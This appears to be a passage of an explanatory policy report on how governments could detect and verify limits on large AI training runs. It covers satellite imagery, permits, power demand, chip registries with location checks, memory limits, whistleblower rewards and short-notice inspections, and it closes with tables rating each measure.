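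Epoch AI usually starts its search for AI data centers with company announcements, news reports or social media posts. Its researchers also search lists of projects waiting for a grid connection, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. They then look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. For example, news reports said Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Researchers found a large area of freshly cleared land there in satellite images and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's site in Indiana.

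Permits can provide details that satellite images don't show. Backup generators usually run on diesel and pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit that lists the number and power of their generators. For Stargate Abilene in Texas, Epoch AI compared power estimates from six sources, including the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

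Outside observers can see a large new site long before it can train anything. The sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025 took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Epoch AI predicted then that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and its latest estimate is 1.475 million. This comparison only partly tests the prediction, because both figures are Epoch AI's own, but it suggests that open sources can give about a year's warning of the largest clusters.

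Outside observers get no such warning when a new tenant moves into an existing site. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in about two months, and little about the buildings had to change. Even when Epoch AI knows a site's size, it often doesn't know who uses the site or how they share it. Satellite images can therefore show that a site could host a frontier run, but not whether one is taking place.

Smaller sites are harder to find, and Epoch AI says it may be missing many below 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site as efficient as Colossus 2 could power about 118,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the example run of 5e26 FLOP in 140 days. Such a site would cost nearly $4 billion and would be visible, but an observer would need a reason to look for it. Some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, even though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

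In countries that don't publish permit records, observers can still estimate the size of a site such as Huawei Horinger from images, company statements and what they know about Huawei's chips. Plans are much harder to check. One report suggests that Horinger could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI treats this as unconfirmed.

Electricity demand is another clue for big runs. Training the 2022 language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or 150 kilowatts on average. The example run would need about 280 megawatts, almost 1,900 times as much, which a grid operator would notice. But the operator couldn't tell from the total whether the customer was training a model, serving users or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would lead to false alarms.

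At the other end of the scale, a group of 16 H100s with cooling and supporting equipment needs about 27 kilowatts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a gigawatt can serve a million American homes, so this could serve about 27. Neither a satellite nor a grid operator could reliably distinguish the group from an ordinary business.

*Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing a paper on verification, suggests that every policy might have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments cannot enforce it. For satellite tracking alone, that point seems to be in the tens of megawatts per site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining satellite images with other methods.

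### Tracking chips instead of buildings

A chip registry could cover sites that are too small to see from space. Each advanced chip would have a unique number, and its owners would have to report when they bought, sold or scrapped it. Ansari thinks this is manageable for new chips because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometers. Chips already sold could also be added, but someone would first have to find them.

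The registry would need to be nearly complete. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a registry covered 95% of them, the remaining 5% would be about one million, enough for six runs like the example. To leave fewer than the 165,000 needed for one run, it would have to cover more than 99%. The unregistered chips would belong to many different owners, though, and a run scattered across them would need extra chips to make up for lost efficiency. If it needed five times as many, 96% coverage would be enough.

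Location verification would check whether registered chips are where their owners say they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the answer takes. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometers away. A slow answer proves much less, since an ordinary network delay could cause it. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

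Sources differ on whether existing chips could report their locations. Ansari says H100s already have security features that could support this through software. Rahman says many older chips lack the necessary firmware, the basic software built into a device, and can't easily get it. Both could be right, because a software update could help with H100s but leave many older chips uncovered for as long as they remain useful. If many chips reported their locations and then stopped, that would itself be a warning sign.

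Other devices could check what chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six kinds of verification, which they call layers:

- Security features inside chips could keep a record of the work they do.
- Network taps could intercept the data that chips send to one another.
- Sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
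- Whistleblower programs could encourage employees to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview employees.
- Intelligence agencies could investigate with their usual methods.

Network taps and sensors could be added to many existing clusters. For example, inspectors could use power measurements to estimate how much computing a data center had done, compare the total with its declared jobs, and seek an explanation for any large difference. Baker and colleagues think these devices need much more research and testing before governments can rely on them. They limit their proposals to rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months, and they treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers.

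New security features inside chips would take longest to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that a built-in meter for counting operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to be useful, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

### Why limit memory as well as speed?

MIRI's proposed treaty originally required registration of clusters faster than 16 H100s. It counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together on one job. A scattered training run was therefore already illegal, but if inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it was part of anything bigger.

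MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per site, the amount in 16 H100s. With less memory at each site, a developer has to train a smaller model or use more sites. MIRI estimated that a developer would need about five times as many sites under this limit, and that the cost would nearly double. Rahman's later paper gives a smaller cost increase, about 50%, for a run of 1e25 FLOP.

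The memory limit can apply immediately to chips already sold, since it only determines who must register and needs no new hardware. Rahman argues that the burden would be small because an ordinary server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But a newer server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 20 H100s, which exceeds even the original speed limit, so the treaty would cover many organizations that own a single modern server.

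### More sites mean more chances of discovery

Splitting a run across many sites makes each site harder to detect but involves more people and purchases. With only 16 H100s per site, the example run would need more than 10,000 sites, even before any loss of efficiency. Someone would have to buy the chips, rent the space, and install and repair the equipment.

Buying the chips for the example run would cost $5.8 billion, and Rahman thinks governments could easily notice private purchases near this scale. Banks already look for customers who split large payments into small ones, and investigators could audit companies suspected of splitting up chip purchases to hide them. A government that bought chips for its own secret program would be much harder to audit.

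The risk of discovery grows quickly with the number of sites. Suppose the authorities have a 1% chance each year of finding any given site, independently of the others. The chance that they find at least one within a year is then 10% for 10 sites, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000. The true chance per site is unknown, and the sites wouldn't be entirely independent, because one bad decision could expose many at once. Finding one site wouldn't necessarily end the run, because modern training methods can continue after losing some machines. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time instead of one by one.

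Rahman proposes rewarding people who report illegal training runs, which could encourage some of those involved to come forward. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports the Senate passed in 2026, would create a similar program for violations of chip export controls. A reward program needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. Employees of a foreign government's secret project might have no safe way to report it.

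Short-notice inspections could then check a tip or another suspicious sign. Rahman points to nuclear arms control, under which the United States and Russia could inspect each other's sites up to 18 times a year. At that rate, visiting 10,000 small sites once would take more than 550 years, so inspectors would need good information about where to go. A country could also refuse to let them in, but Baker and colleagues note that the authorities could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, as happens with nuclear agreements.

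### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rated six measures by how effective they would be against private groups and against governments. He also rated how much each would burden people who aren't breaking any rules. The last column adds whether each measure works on chips already sold.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? | Works on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
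| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No | Yes |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No | Yes |
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes | Registry yes, location checks only on some |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Yes |
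| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments rather than test results. No measure gets more than a medium rating against a state, which can protect its own sites, control its own records and punish people who talk. Rahman defends the recommended measures by arguing that each makes the others more effective. For example, a memory limit forces the developer to use more sites, which means more potential whistleblowers.

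The very low rating for traffic monitoring applies to the case Rahman writes about, in which internet providers try to find small sites among millions of ordinary customers. He estimates that a small site could need less bandwidth than an average American household has. Most internet traffic is also encrypted, so its content wouldn't help. Seferis and Fist do rely on network traffic to detect split jobs, but they are writing about a few cloud companies watching very large clusters.

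### Would this mean controlling all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that governing AI through computing power would ultimately require control over distributed computing in general. If any group of connected machines might be training a model, a government trying to prevent this would have to monitor them all. Limiting bandwidth would also be intrusive, because it would slow the internet for everyone to stop a few illegal runs. The monitoring infrastructure could also be used for other purposes, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could expose secrets and concentrate power.

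The usual reply is that monitoring may only need to make an illegal run so slow, expensive and risky that few people attempt it. Seferis and Fist say that complete prevention isn't feasible. They would count their method as a success if it forced a frontier run to take at least three years, because the frontier would have moved on by then. Rahman's estimates support this reply, because they put the hardware cost of a scattered run of 1e26 FLOP at more than 100 times that of a run of 1e25 FLOP.

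This reply is convincing for frontier runs because they need specialized chips that few companies make, in numbers that few people can afford. A rule about thousands of such chips would not affect ordinary computers. Mueller's objection is stronger if the aim is to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, because as training becomes more efficient, the rules would have to cover more and more ordinary equipment.

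Runs that invite the public to join are easy to detect because anyone can find out about them. But Kryś and colleagues point out that a fully decentralized run would have no central operator whom a government could order to stop. No run has yet been fully decentralized. Pluralis-8B, for example, depended on a central admission service.

### Which signals would expose each route?

Most of these measures are poorly suited to detecting hacked machines, because the chips stay where they belong and remain registered to their lawful owners, and the hackers don't need to buy hardware or hire people to install it. The owner has the best chance of detecting the hack, because they can see unexplained bills, heat or computing jobs.

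The ratings in the table are rough judgments. They assume that providers cooperate and that governments have adopted the proposed measures. "Many small sites" means sites that the developer controls without a cloud provider.

| Signal | One large rental | Several rentals | Many small sites | Hacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Strong | Strong if providers share records | None | Weak, because it points to the victim |
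| Chip-hours and speed | Strong | Strong if providers share records | None | Strong for a watchful owner of a large cluster |
| Data leaving the site | Weak, because most traffic stays inside | Strong for large clusters | Weak | Moderate for clusters, weak for homes |
| Satellite images, permits and power demand | Show the site but not the job | Show only the larger sites | Very weak | Very weak |
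| Chip registry and location checks | Show where the chips are, not their use | Show where the chips are, not their use | Strong for registered chips | Weak, because the chips haven't moved |
| Purchases and contracts | Strong | Moderate | Strong for private buyers, weaker for states | None |
| Whistleblowers | Moderate | Moderate | Strong for private groups, weak for states | Weak, because few people need to know |
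| Short-notice inspections | Strong | Strong if inspectors know all the sites | Moderate, because one site may lead to others | Weak without a report from an owner |
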